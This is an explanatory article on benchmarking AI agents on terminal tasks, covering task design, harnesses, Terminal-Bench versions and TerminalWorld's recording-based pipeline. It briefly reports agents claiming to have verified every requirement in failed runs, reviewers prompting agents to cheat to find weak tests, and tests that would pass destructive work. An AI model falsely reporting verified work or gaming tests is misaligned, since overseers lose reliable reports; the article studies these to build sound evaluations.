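# Evaluating AI agents on real terminal tasks and how success depends on task length

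## What a terminal task is and how an agent is tested on one

Terminal benchmarks measure how well AI agents operate a computer by typing commands. Each one is a collection of tasks with automatic checks. After an agent attempts a task, a program inspects the result. The main measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that satisfy the checks. Since 2025, researchers have also used such results to estimate how long a task an agent can complete with a given reliability, where a task's length is the time it takes a human.

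A terminal is a text interface in which a user types commands and reads the computer's output. Typing `ls` lists the files in the current folder, and `grep error api.log` prints every line of the file api.log that contains "error". The terminal only carries text in and out, and a separate program, the shell, interprets the commands. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two, though most people use the words loosely. A user can use a terminal to edit files, install software, start a web server, train a model or log in to another machine.

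An agent is a language model that acts in steps, issuing commands and reading the results until it stops. Many commercial agents do much of their work in a terminal, and the launch page of Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark, gives three practical reasons for this. Language models work best with text, which is all a terminal requires. The commands are powerful and mostly well documented. A terminal is also easy to confine to an isolated system, where a mistake does little harm. Bin and colleagues add that an agent working through windows and buttons has to infer the state of the machine largely from how the screen looks, whereas a command returns its output, error messages and an exit code (a number that is zero, by convention, when the command succeeded) in a form the model can read directly.

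### The loop

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in Terminus 2, a plain agent program that the makers of Terminal-Bench released alongside the benchmark. At each step, the program sends the model the current contents of the terminal. The model replies in a fixed format with four fields: an analysis of the terminal's contents, a plan, the commands to type next, and whether the task is complete. The program types the commands and sends back the new output. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is complete or time runs out.

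Changes made by one command persist into later steps. If step three deletes a file, the file is still gone at step four, and if step three opens a program that takes over the screen, step four starts inside that program. At Terminal-Bench's launch, an earlier version of Terminus, running the model GPT-4.1, had to build the Linux kernel from source. It installed the text editor nano, could not use the interactive session properly, and gave up without trying another tool.

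The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes it results and manages its memory. Examples include Terminus 2 and products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the scaffold can have a large effect. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2026) tabulated 10,947 attempts at that version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.5% under Terminus 2 and 74.9% under a scaffold called Terminus-KIRA.

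The harness is a separate piece of software that sets up each task, starts the agent, and records and scores the run. The word is used in two ways. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces it to software testing, where a test harness runs a program under controlled conditions and observes it. But *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as "a model plus a harness", so "harness" there means roughly what "scaffold" means above. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two by calling them an "evaluation harness" and an "agent harness". When comparing two published scores, it helps to know which of the two changed.

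### The four parts of a task

A task consists of an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution. Harbor, an open-source harness, defines these in files in a single folder, along with a settings file that specifies the time limit, the number of processors and the memory (Harbor documentation, *Task Structure*).

The agent works from an instruction, a short text in ordinary language that should describe the result and leave the method open. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on the experience of Terminal-Bench's contributors, offers a rough test of whether an instruction is complete. If two experts each wrote checks from the instruction alone, any answer that passed one expert's checks should pass the other's.

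The container is an isolated, reproducible copy of a computer system, with the files and programs the task needs. Each attempt begins in a fresh copy, so a failed attempt cannot affect the next one.

The test suite is the set of automatic checks that determine whether the container's final state counts as success. *Tasks*, Terminal-Bench's guide for task writers, says to keep the tests out of the container's image, because the harness copies them in after the agent has finished. An agent that could open the tests beforehand could often find the answers in them.

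The reference solution is a script known to complete the task. The harness can run it in place of an agent, and if every test then passes, the task is solvable and the tests accept at least one right answer. This is worth checking before paying for hundreds of runs. According to Anthropic's guide, when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task. Running the script directly is best. Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a version of the benchmark for another harness, can also ask a model to run the script, but models sometimes fail to do so.

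### A log task from start to finish

Here is a small invented task of a common type. The instruction reads:

> The folder /app/logs holds seven log files. For each file, count how many times the string "error" occurs, in upper or lower case. Write the counts to /app/result.txt, one line per file, in the form `name: count`. Include files where the count is zero.

The container holds an ordinary Linux system and the seven files. The reference solution is a loop:

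```
cd /app/logs
for f in *.log; do
  n=$(grep -oi error "$f" | wc -l)
  echo "$f: $n"
done > /app/result.txt
```

For each file, `grep -oi` prints every match on its own line, `wc -l` counts those lines, and `echo` prints the name and the number.

The test suite checks that /app/result.txt exists, that it contains seven lines in the required form, and that the names and counts match the expected ones. The expected counts are stored in the test folder. Recomputing them from /app/logs would give wrong counts if the agent had altered the logs.

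Suppose an agent lists seven files with `ls /app/logs`, then runs `grep -ci error *.log` in that folder. The output is `api.log:14` and six similar lines. The agent adds the missing space after each colon, saves the lines to /app/result.txt, prints the file to check it, and reports that the job is done. It fails the task because `-c` counts matching lines rather than matches, and one line of api.log contains two matches, "ERROR: retry failed with error 104". The correct count for api.log is 15.

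When the agent stops, the harness copies in the tests and runs them. The file exists and has the right form, but one of its seven lines has the wrong count, so the test script writes a 0 to a reward file instead of a 1 for success. Terminal-Bench scoring is all or nothing, according to Inspect Evals' documentation, so the six correct lines get no credit. The harness then reads the reward file and includes the attempt in the pass rate.

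The agent's confident report has no effect on the score. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 by one pairing of model and scaffold. In 35 of them the agent ended with a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. No harness in that study showed agents the acceptance criterion, so each agent had to make up its own check, and an agent that has misread the task will tend to misread it again when checking. In the log example, running `grep -ci` a second time would have confirmed the wrong answer.

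Agents also go wrong in less orderly ways. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reproduces a run on a very similar job, counting "error" in a set of log files. The agent wrote its counts to a file, found eight lines where it expected seven, and printed the file to see why. It then counted the files in an unrelated system folder. Still, short log tasks are no longer hard for good agents. Terminal-Bench 2.0 includes one called log-summary-date-ranges, which agents passed on 115 of 123 attempts in simonw's table.

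An agent can pass the three checks in many ways. It could solve the task in Python, or open each file and count by eye. It could make ten false starts, list the files in any order (provided the test compares the lines as a set) and leave scraps of code behind. Most benchmark designers want this freedom. Bercovich's rule is to grade the outcome, so a task cannot require the editor emacs when vim would do. He allows constraints on method only to guard against cheating. Agents do use this freedom. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of the same name that they built from recordings of people's terminal sessions. They compared the commands in successful attempts with those in the reference solutions and found a median overlap of only 21.4%.

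The same freedom means that an agent could count correctly, delete the whole log folder and still pass, because no test checks the folder afterwards. The author could add a check that the seven files are unchanged, but would have to anticipate the problem. Tests can also fail an agent that followed its instructions. If the instruction had said only "write the counts to a file", an agent that chose /app/counts.txt would have complied and still failed. Anthropic's guide reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found this kind of fault in a task that asked for a script without saying where to put it, while the tests assumed a particular place.

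### Human time, agent time and number of commands

The size of the log task can be measured in at least three ways. Someone comfortable in a shell might need five minutes, an agent might need half a minute, and the reference solution is five lines long. These measures diverge much more on other tasks.

Human time is how long a skilled person with little prior context takes to complete a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it for most of its tasks by paying professionals to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who already knew the system would often be faster.

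Agent time is the time that elapses while the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. In simonw's data, successful attempts averaged about seven minutes and failed ones about nine. These averages exclude runs that ended in an error, nearly always because time ran out. Agent time also depends on factors unrelated to the task, such as the speed of the model's servers.

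The number of commands is a poor guide to either. One command can start a build that takes an hour, while twenty exploratory commands can take only a minute. An agent's step count is even harder to interpret, since a single turn of the loop may contain several commands. Chu and colleagues ran the model GPT-5.5 under two scaffolds on the same 200 tasks. It averaged 14.8 turns and 3.0 minutes per task under Terminus 2, and 29.3 turns but only 1.6 minutes under Codex CLI.

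Human time does not change with the model or the scaffold, so it can serve as a common scale for the length of tasks. An agent's success curve gives its probability of success as a function of human time, and its time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. The time horizon is not how long the agent can run unattended. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, or run all night on a task it never completes.

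The value of a pass rate or a time horizon depends on where the tasks come from, because a job that somebody did in a terminal may call for different abilities than a problem that an expert devised to be hard for agents. It also depends on how success changes with task length, since an agent that nearly always completes jobs that take a person five minutes may complete few that take a day. Finally, it depends on whether the result carries over to other work, where instructions are vaguer and nobody has written a test suite.

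## Making tasks from recordings of real terminal sessions

Tasks that people really do can come from recordings of someone doing them. A recording contains the commands and their output, but no instruction, container or test suite, and the useful commands are mixed with typos and retries. Chu and colleagues built TerminalWorld by having language models supply the missing parts, and they call tasks made this way "authentic by construction". They started with 80,870 recordings and ended with 1,530 tasks.

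### From recording to task

The recordings come from asciinema, a website where people share terminal sessions for teaching and collaboration. The recordings are text rather than video, so a program can read every command and its output directly. Chu and colleagues collected these transcripts with their titles and descriptions.

The first round of filtering removed 88% of the recordings. About 37% of all recordings were trivial (fewer than three commands, or only seconds long) or contained private or dangerous material, such as passwords or commands that delete everything. Another 27% involved a graphical application or a full-screen program, such as the text editors vim and nano. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored recordings for quality and rejected a further 8% as aimless exploration. Under 1% depended on an outside resource that had disappeared. These shares add up to about 73%, so the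 published breakdown doesn't explain the removal of the other 15% or so. The filters also excluded Windows sessions and proprietary software, which may explain part of the gap.

For each of the 9,492 remaining recordings, the same model inferred what the person was trying to achieve and wrote an instruction. The instruction had to describe the final state without naming commands or listing steps. It had to give the exact path and format of any output and leave out incidental details, such as a banner the person had printed. The model also extracted a reference solution, dropping typos, failed attempts and repeated commands.

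Suppose someone had recorded the log task from the previous section. The transcript might show a mistyped command, a first attempt with `grep -c`, a look inside api.log, and finally a working loop that prints seven counts to the screen. The model would keep the loop and add a line that wasn't in the recording, which saves the counts to /app/result.txt. The tests need this file because they can only inspect what remains after the session ends.

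A recording also contains little information about the machine it came from. Chu and colleagues had an agent, Claude Code, write a Dockerfile (the recipe for building a container), build it, run the reference solution and use any error messages to fix the Dockerfile. They forbade the agent from faking any program that the solution needed. They counted the attempt as a success if the solution finished with an exit code of 0. This is a modest standard, because a shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so an earlier command can fail unnoticed.

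This stage produced 5,035 working environments, a little over half of those attempted. In over 90% of the failures, the agent reached its limit on turns or spending, or the software running it crashed. A larger budget would presumably have saved more tasks. Base images that no longer exist and network errors caused under 2% of the failures.

Finally, the agent compared the container's files before and after the reference solution ran, and wrote tests for the differences. It was instructed to avoid brittle checks, such as ones that depend on a timestamp.

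### The three trials

Each test suite then had to survive three sorts of trial, each in a fresh container.

| Trial | What runs | Required result | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | The reference solution | Every test passes | Tests that reject correct work |
| No action | Nothing | Every test fails | Tests that pass before any work |
| Partial solution | The reference solution with steps removed | At least one test fails | Tests that accept unfinished work |

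In the log task, the complete loop must pass. An untouched container must fail because it has no result.txt, and a loop that stops after six of the seven files must also fail.

The full-solution trial uses only one correct answer, so it cannot expose a test that rejects a different correct answer, for example by requiring the files in alphabetical order. The partial trials use unfinished solutions rather than mistaken ones, so a suite that checked only for seven well-formed lines could pass all three trials and still accept the wrong counts from `grep -c`.

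The no-action rule also has a drawback. Taken literally, it forbids a separate test to check that the agent left the log files intact, because that test would pass before the agent had done anything.

When a suite failed a trial, the agent repaired the tests and, where necessary, changed the instruction to match them. Each change to the instruction can take the task further from the recording. Of the 5,035 tasks, 1,530 eventually passed. The agent judged about 61% of the rejected tasks impossible to solve or to verify, and about 37% exceeded the cost limit.

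Chu and colleagues offer some evidence that the surviving tests work. Agents often pass with commands quite unlike those in the reference solution, so the tests accept alternatives. By their analysis, the agent in 66.4% of failed attempts followed a reasonable plan but got an important detail of the final state wrong. In one case, the instruction specified a network policy in the syntax of Calico, a networking tool, but the agent used the standard Kubernetes syntax. This evidence does not show how often the tests reject correct work or accept incorrect work.

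### The Verified subset and the audit of intent

Chu and colleagues compare agents on TerminalWorld-Verified, a subset of 200 tasks. Four of them reviewed the subset by hand. They built each container, ran the reference solution step by step, made repairs, and confirmed that the instruction stated every condition in the tests.

They chose the 200 tasks to keep the mix of categories close to the full benchmark's, and no category's share changed by more than about six percentage points. Within each category, they favoured complex tasks with specialised tools. The average reference solution in this selection has 14.8 commands, compared with 12.0 in the full set. The best model's pass rate of 62.5% is for this harder selection, so agents might do better on the full set.

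In a separate audit, three authors checked whether the tasks preserve what people were doing in the recordings. They independently examined 150 tasks drawn at random from the full benchmark. Each auditor first read only the transcript, title and description, and wrote one sentence describing what the person seemed to want. The auditor then looked at the instruction, solution and tests, and rated the task as faithful, drifted or unrelated. By majority vote, 136 of the 150 tasks (90.7%) were faithful and 14 had drifted. Individual auditors rated between 88.7% and 92.7% of the tasks as faithful.

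The drifted tasks went wrong in three main ways:

- The main goal of the recording was missing, and only a secondary step survived. An invented example would be a recording in which someone sets up automatic log rotation and then counts errors as a check, turned into a task that asks only for the count.
- The model took an intermediate step or a side effect for the goal, as if a person had counted errors to decide which service to restart, and the task ended at the count.
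- The task replaced the real workflow with an imitation, so that an agent no longer had to do what the person did. This happened despite the ban on fake programs.

Writing down the intent before seeing the task was a good precaution, because a plausible instruction could bias how an auditor reads a messy transcript. But the auditors were the benchmark's authors, and they were guessing what strangers had intended. The sample is also small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. If it is 90.7%, roughly 140 of the 1,530 tasks test something other than what the person set out to do.

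### How authentic the tasks are

"Authentic" could mean that each task comes from something a person really did, or that the tasks together resemble what people usually do in a terminal. The audit supports the first claim fairly well. The second is much harder to defend, because almost every stage of the pipeline selects some kinds of work over others.

The people who upload recordings make the first selection. Chu and colleagues treat this as an advantage, describing the collection as self-curated and vetted by humans, and it probably does improve quality. But people tend to publish what they think others will want to watch, and few would upload a recording of an afternoon spent looking for a wrong setting. Chu and colleagues call the recordings "mostly pre-planned showcases rather than messy debugging sessions" to explain why a model can extract clean solutions from them. That is a fair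 point about how the tasks are built, but it counts against the claim that they represent everyday work.

The example tasks on the benchmark's website, TerminalWorld (2026), which gives one from each category, support this. One, rated very hard and included in the Verified subset, asks the agent to demonstrate that several programming languages work by running a "Hello World" program in each. Few people need this done, but it makes a good demonstration. Others are ordinary jobs, such as converting stereo sound files to mono or moving an SSH server (which accepts remote logins) to a different port. Only 36 of the 1,530 tasks are in the debugging and testing category.

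Chu and colleagues limit TerminalWorld to commands that print text and leave full-screen programs to future work. This probably distorts the mix of tasks more than it first appears to, because the rule excludes the whole recording even if someone spent twenty minutes configuring a server and opened vim only once to change a line. Editing a configuration file is a very common step in system administration.

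Some of the later losses also depend on the agent that built the tasks. Claude Code had to reconstruct each environment and write tests within a budget, so jobs that were difficult for it were more likely to be lost, and these may well be difficult for other agents too. Overall, 1.9% of the recordings became tasks. Much of this loss is harmless, since two-command sessions wouldn't be useful in a benchmark. Chu and colleagues compare the mix of categories in the Verified subset with that in the full benchmark, but comparing the full benchmark with the original recordings would help most here.

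Even a faithful task can only reproduce part of the original situation. In one Verified task, the agent must back up a folder to a Google Cloud storage bucket. The containers have no network connection during evaluation, so the agent cannot reach Google, and any service that responds in Google's place is a reconstruction. Some tasks are also dated. About 10% of the present tasks use old systems such as Ubuntu 16.04 and CentOS 6, though rerunning the pipeline as new recordings appear should keep the benchmark current.

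TerminalWorld avoids one problem with expert-written benchmarks, whose authors may start writing puzzles when they try to defeat agents. A pass rate on TerminalWorld is best read as performance on reproducible jobs that people chose to demonstrate.

### Other records of real work

Benchmark makers used repository issues before anyone used terminal recordings. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a site that hosts code, and pairs them with the code changes that resolved them. It runs the project's own tests to check whether an agent's change works. This approach is convenient because the record already contains a task description, a solution and tests.

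But developers write issues for one another, and much of their work is never described in one. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent inside JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes account for 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, but well under half of the engineers' messages in sessions where the engineer sent at least three. In the other messages, engineers asked the agent to explain code, plan, review, reorganise or run something.

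Logs of coding agents capture more of this variety and, unlike asciinema recordings, include requests in the user's own words. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public collection, which has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Over 45% of the agents' actions are terminal commands, but the work always centres on a code repository, whereas TerminalWorld includes system administration and networking tasks.

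Several groups have turned such logs into benchmarks. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) and *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng et al., 2026) both drew on an early release of SWE-chat. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li et al., 2026) used one organisation's logs of OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) used requests that developers at Meta had typed into a coding assistant.

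| Benchmark | Makers | Starting records | Tasks | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalWorld | Chu and colleagues | 80,870 terminal recordings | 1,530 | An instruction inferred from the commands |
| CropChat | Lu and colleagues | 5,851 agent sessions | 242 | One instruction merged from all the user's messages |
| SWE-Together | Wu and colleagues | 11,260 agent sessions | 109 | The user's first message, then replies from a simulated user |
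| RealClawBench | Lv and colleagues | 110,170 agent sessions | 281 | The user's request, rewritten to stand alone |
| Harvest | Jha and colleagues | Tens of thousands of code changes | 132 | The developer's request, word for word |

Users seldom put the whole task in their first message, and the last column reflects this difficulty. In 87.6% of the tasks that Lu and colleagues built, some requirement came from a later message, and about 14% of the tasks spanned more than one session. For these multi-session tasks, an instruction written from the first message alone covered only 26% of the requirements, while one written from the full record covered 75%.

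Merging everything into one instruction recovers most of what the user wanted, but it gives the agent much clearer instructions than the original agent had. Jha and colleagues keep the original wording, including undefined company jargon, but use only conversations with a single request. Wu and colleagues try to preserve the exchange by having a language model play the user and pass on the recorded user's follow-up requests when the new agent's work calls for them. However, a new agent may do something that the recorded user never had to respond to. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a simulator that instead writes new replies based on the user's goals and conditions.

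Lu and colleagues could also run a better audit than one based on recordings by strangers, because they had access to the people who did the work, who did not have to guess what the user had meant. Four engineers at one company reviewed 28 tasks made from their own team's sessions, with two engineers reviewing each task. They accepted the boundaries of the reconstructed job in 94.6% of reviews. They stopped a few reviews early over a disagreement about the boundaries or the sessions, and accepted the written instruction in all 52 of the others. The sample was small and came from a single company.

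#### What filtering does to the sample

These pipelines also discard nearly all sessions, and how much they keep depends heavily on their filtering rules. From the same 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, Wu and colleagues obtained 48 tasks and Lu and colleagues obtained 242. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which required replayable sessions, kept 206 sessions from 13 developers out of the 8,866 in a later release.

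A low yield does not necessarily distort the mix of tasks. Lv and colleagues compared their final 281 tasks with the 76,155 logged sessions in which the agent had used tools. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence stayed below 0.045 for the type of task and for the numbers of user messages, available tools and tool calls. TerminalWorld would benefit from the same check, although it covers only what researchers can count. Lv and colleagues expect that their filtering still more often removed or simplified tasks that depended on private services, passwords or graphical programs.

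Agent logs are also biased towards work that an agent has already done successfully. The software behind SWE-chat saves a session when the user commits code, so a session that the user gave up on may leave no trace. The recorded sessions average 73.2 out of 100 on a rating of success. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the average would be 58.6 if abandoned, unrecorded sessions made up 20% of the total and each deserved a zero. Jha and colleagues select for success more strictly, using only requests that led to an approved and merged change. A benchmark built this way will tend to miss the jobs at which agents fail, which evaluators most want to find. Terminal recordings of people have an advantage here, but may lose it if an agent has to rebuild the recorded work.

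#### Tests written after the fact

Recorded sessions rarely come with suitable tests. In CropChat, 57.9% of the original code changes touched no test file, so Lu and colleagues, like Chu and colleagues, had a model write the tests. To measure how often these tests were wrong, Lu and colleagues took two models' solutions to 30 tasks and had another model, GPT-6 Astra, judge which were correct. The first versions of the tests rejected 68% of one model's correct solutions and 81% of the other's.

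To improve the tests, Lu and colleagues created deliberately broken solutions, each violating a single requirement, and required the tests to reject them all. For the log task, one such solution could use `grep -c`. They also had a fresh agent attempt each task, and revised the tests wherever their verdict disagreed with a reading of the agent's work. Wrongful rejections fell to 34% and 49% for the two models, but wrongful acceptances rose from 8% to 24% of incorrect solutions for one model and from 12.5% to 30% for the other.

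The tests for these 30 tasks had all needed revision, so the rates are probably worse than average. Still, TerminalWorld's three trials include neither of these steps, and the first versions of Lu and colleagues' tests suggest that model-written tests can be wrong very often. Tests from real projects can be unreliable too. Measured the same way, SWE-Bench Pro's official tests rejected 32.5% of correct solutions and accepted 40% of incorrect ones.

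#### Whose work counts as typical

Lv and colleagues also compared existing benchmarks with their logs. On the scale from 0 to 1, Terminal-Bench 2.0 lies 0.905 from the OpenClaw sessions and RealClawBench 0.146. Lv and colleagues say that these figures measure closeness to one group of users, and the categories themselves came from OpenClaw use, so the figures don't settle which benchmark is more realistic. An administrator of Linux servers could reasonably find Terminal-Bench closer to their work.

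Slinko and colleagues sorted the messages in three public collections of agent sessions in the same way as the JetBrains messages, and each collection had a different mix of requests. They conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, so benchmark makers should name the use they have in mind and measure that. This seems right, and it applies to terminal recordings too. An organisation that wants to know how an agent would handle its own work would do better to sample that work than to rely on asciinema or SWE-chat. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

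### Privacy and consent

Terminal sessions and agent logs can expose passwords, names, private addresses and unpublished code. The people in them were also working for purposes other than testing AI. Chu and colleagues rely on the recordings being public, and argue that their pipeline uses them for learning, much as a human visitor would. They also followed the site's rules for automated access. They publish a link to each recording rather than a copy, so a person who deletes a recording also makes it unavailable through the benchmark. This protection is only partial, because the published task still contains the reference solution, which a model distilled from the person's own commands. While the link works, it also leads to a worked solution that may end up in models' training data.

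SWE-chat has clearer consent, since the developers it recorded installed a logging tool and published the logs themselves. Baumann and colleagues included only repositories whose licences allow redistribution, and removed personal details and credentials before release. Still, agreeing to public logging is not quite the same as agreeing to have one's sessions used as test material. Other researchers have used sessions without any such opt-in. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a 2026 analysis of developers' sessions, they searched GitHub for chat histories exported by the tool SpecStory and collected 14,789 from public repositories.

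RealClawBench uses sessions only from employees of the organisation that ran the agent, and the organisation authorised their use under its own data procedures. Lv and colleagues had people review every task for private material, and rejected any task they could not make safe without changing its meaning. Jha and colleagues could not publish Harvest because it contains Meta's proprietary code. Keeping it private makes models less likely to have trained on the answers, but it also means outsiders can examine the method but not the tasks.

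## Making tasks by expert design or automatic generation

Benchmark makers who have no recording of a real session to start from can ask an expert to write a task or have a model generate one. Terminal-Bench consists of designed tasks, which experts write for the benchmark. Generated tasks come mainly from a model, and AI developers mostly use them to train agents.

### Terminal-Bench and its versions

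A group led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a non-profit that supports computing research, released the first version of Terminal-Bench in May 2025. Anyone could contribute a task. *CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 93 contributors and 229 tasks, including those in the first two versions.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
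| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | Much harder tasks in more fields |
| 4.0 | By late August 2026 | 66 | More time and computing power, 19 repairs, 8 removals |
| 4.1 | By late November 2026 | 66 | New tests for the same tasks |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 replaced the first version after six months because agents were improving quickly and some tasks had turned out to be unreliable, according to Merrill and Shaw's *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (2025). One task involved downloading from YouTube, which kept changing its defences against bots, so a method that worked one day could fail the next. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that the tasks in version 2.0 span 16 categories, the largest of which is software engineering, with 26 tasks.

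People and language models checked every task in version 2.0, but a later audit found faults in 28 of the 89. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) sorted these into three kinds. Nine tasks relied on something outside the container that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid approach. In others, the instruction didn't match the tests. For example, one instruction specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

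*Benchmarks as Software*, a study of this audit, compared 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). After the repairs, no task remained that every agent failed, so some of the tasks that had looked hardest were broken.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is now too easy to separate the best agents. Snorkel AI, which sells training and evaluation data, lists GPT-6 Astra first in September 2026 with 87.4% on its page *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The next four entries on Harbor's official leaderboard are within two points of that score, about the margin of error.

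For version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team asked contributors for work that someone would be paid to do. It wanted 100 tasks, of which the best models would solve at most 30% at release. It launched with 74, and GPT-5.6 Sol led the first results with 34.4%. A launch score like this mostly reflects the difficulty the team aimed for. But the harder tasks did separate models better. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 on version 3.0.

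#### How reviewers check a task

A contributor to version 3.0 proposes an idea for a task and builds it once a maintainer approves. Justin Bauer, a Terminal-Bench reviewer who works at Snorkel AI, describes the later checks in the company's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). Automatic checks catch structural faults, such as a test that could download something during scoring. An automated reviewer then applies 35 criteria, including whether someone could work out the tests from the instruction alone. The task must also pass the same full-solution and no-action trials as TerminalWorld's tasks.

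Reviewers also run strong agents on the task and read the logs to find out why the agents failed. In a separate trial, they tell agents to cheat. If one succeeds, the task goes back for repair, which often means rewriting the tests. The three trials behind TerminalWorld include no such check.

Some faulty tasks were still in the finished set. Bauer checked whether the hardest tasks were possible, and a small number were not. In some of these, the instruction conflicted with the tests, and in others the time limit was too short for the work the reference solution assumed.

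Version 4.0 fixed many such problems. The Terminal-Bench team gave every task an eight-hour limit, so leading models now rarely run out of time. It also removed two tasks because all the latest models solved them in all five attempts, two because models refused them, two because their solutions were public, and two because they had unresolved faults.

The team also changed what the version numbers mean. A new first digit means developers must rerun their agents. A new second digit, as in 4.1, means they only need to regrade old runs with the new tests. They can do this because, since version 3.0, the harness has saved the files an agent produces and tested them in a separate container.

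#### Current scores

In late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Artificial Analysis is an independent tester that runs the agents itself, so its figures can differ from those on the official leaderboard. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so each is worth about 1.5 points, and first and third place are about two tasks apart.

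The best score has about doubled since version 3.0 launched in July. Models improved in those four months, but version 4.0 also allowed them more time and fixed unfair tasks, so the increase overstates their progress.

### What makes a good task

The maintainers' experience also led to a guide for task writers, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026). Bercovich argues that a benchmark task should test whether an agent can succeed without help, but that most people write tasks as they would write prompts, adding hints and emphasis. He compares a good task to an interview question for a very senior engineer, and says that two paragraphs should be enough to describe it.

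#### Difficulty should come from the problem

A good task under this rule is to speed up a small program to meet a demanding target. The instruction is short, but the agent has to find an idea that works. A bad task is an easy calculation whose answer must be in an elaborate format, so that agents fail for writing a dollar sign where the tests expect a plain number. Bercovich calls this clerical difficulty. He accepts that formatting matters, but Terminal-Bench is meant to measure something else. An organisation that wants an agent to prepare invoices might reasonably want to test formatting too.

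Making a task bigger doesn't help either. The log task from the first section would take longer with seventy files, but the same loop would solve it. Tight limits on time or memory are worse, because the same solution can then pass on one machine and fail on a nearly identical one. The eight tasks in version 2.0 with insufficient resources had this problem.

The rule is hard to follow completely, even for its author. In Bercovich's favourite of his own tasks, the agent must install Windows XP inside an emulator, a program that imitates another computer. The hard part is preparing an installation disc with every setup question answered in advance, because a single unexpected window stops the process. But the agent then spends 30 to 60 minutes waiting for the installation to finish. The maintainers left the task out of version 1.0 because it ran for too long.

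#### Tests should check outcomes

Bercovich reviewed a task that required the agent to set permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some tests tried the operations as different users, which is a good choice because any correct arrangement passes. Others compared the permission settings themselves with expected values. This is a bad choice because different settings might achieve the same result.

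The Windows XP task shows how much an author can check through outcome testing. Its tests search the virtual disk for 12 specific Windows files and compare a screenshot with pictures of the real login screen. They don't examine how the agent installed Windows.

Some outcomes vary too much for a clear test. Bercovich wrote a task in which the agent trains a model that represents words as lists of numbers. With a well-trained model, subtracting "woman" from "queen" and adding "man" should give something close to "king". He ran the task 25 times, and "king" ranked anywhere from first to fortieth among the nearest words. He was never satisfied with the test. A strict test would sometimes fail good work, but loosening it might let poor work pass.

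#### A task should be hard for a human expert

The rubric for version 3.0 excludes any task that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days. Writing a simple compiler is a bad choice because it is a common course project. The Windows XP installation is a better task because it requires knowledge of boot discs, emulators and an obsolete installer, and few people know all three.

Bercovich treats this rule as a starting point, because people and models find different things hard. Cross-referencing a million lines of logs could take a person days, but a model can do it in seconds. Most people find the text editor nano simple, but both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 failed to use it. He therefore advises authors to run several strong agents, in batches of five attempts, and study what the failures have in common.

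Testing tasks on agents is sensible, but it affects what the benchmark measures. If two tasks would each take an expert a day and agents pass only one, reviewers are more likely to keep the one they fail, so the benchmark will make agents look worse at day-long work than they are in general. It may also disadvantage the models used in the trials, since the tasks kept are ones those models failed.

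### Generating tasks automatically

Researchers generate tasks mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that led to success. This requires thousands of tasks with automatic checks. Hand-written benchmarks have at most a few hundred, and training on them would spoil them as tests.

#### Endless Terminals

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with no source material. A program randomly picks a category (such as log analysis), a level of complexity and a scenario. A language model then uses these to write an instruction and a hidden description of the exact files and the expected result.

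The model next writes a container and tests of its starting state, and has up to three rounds to correct the container if those tests fail. It then uses the hidden description to write the final tests, which must fail when run before any work begins.

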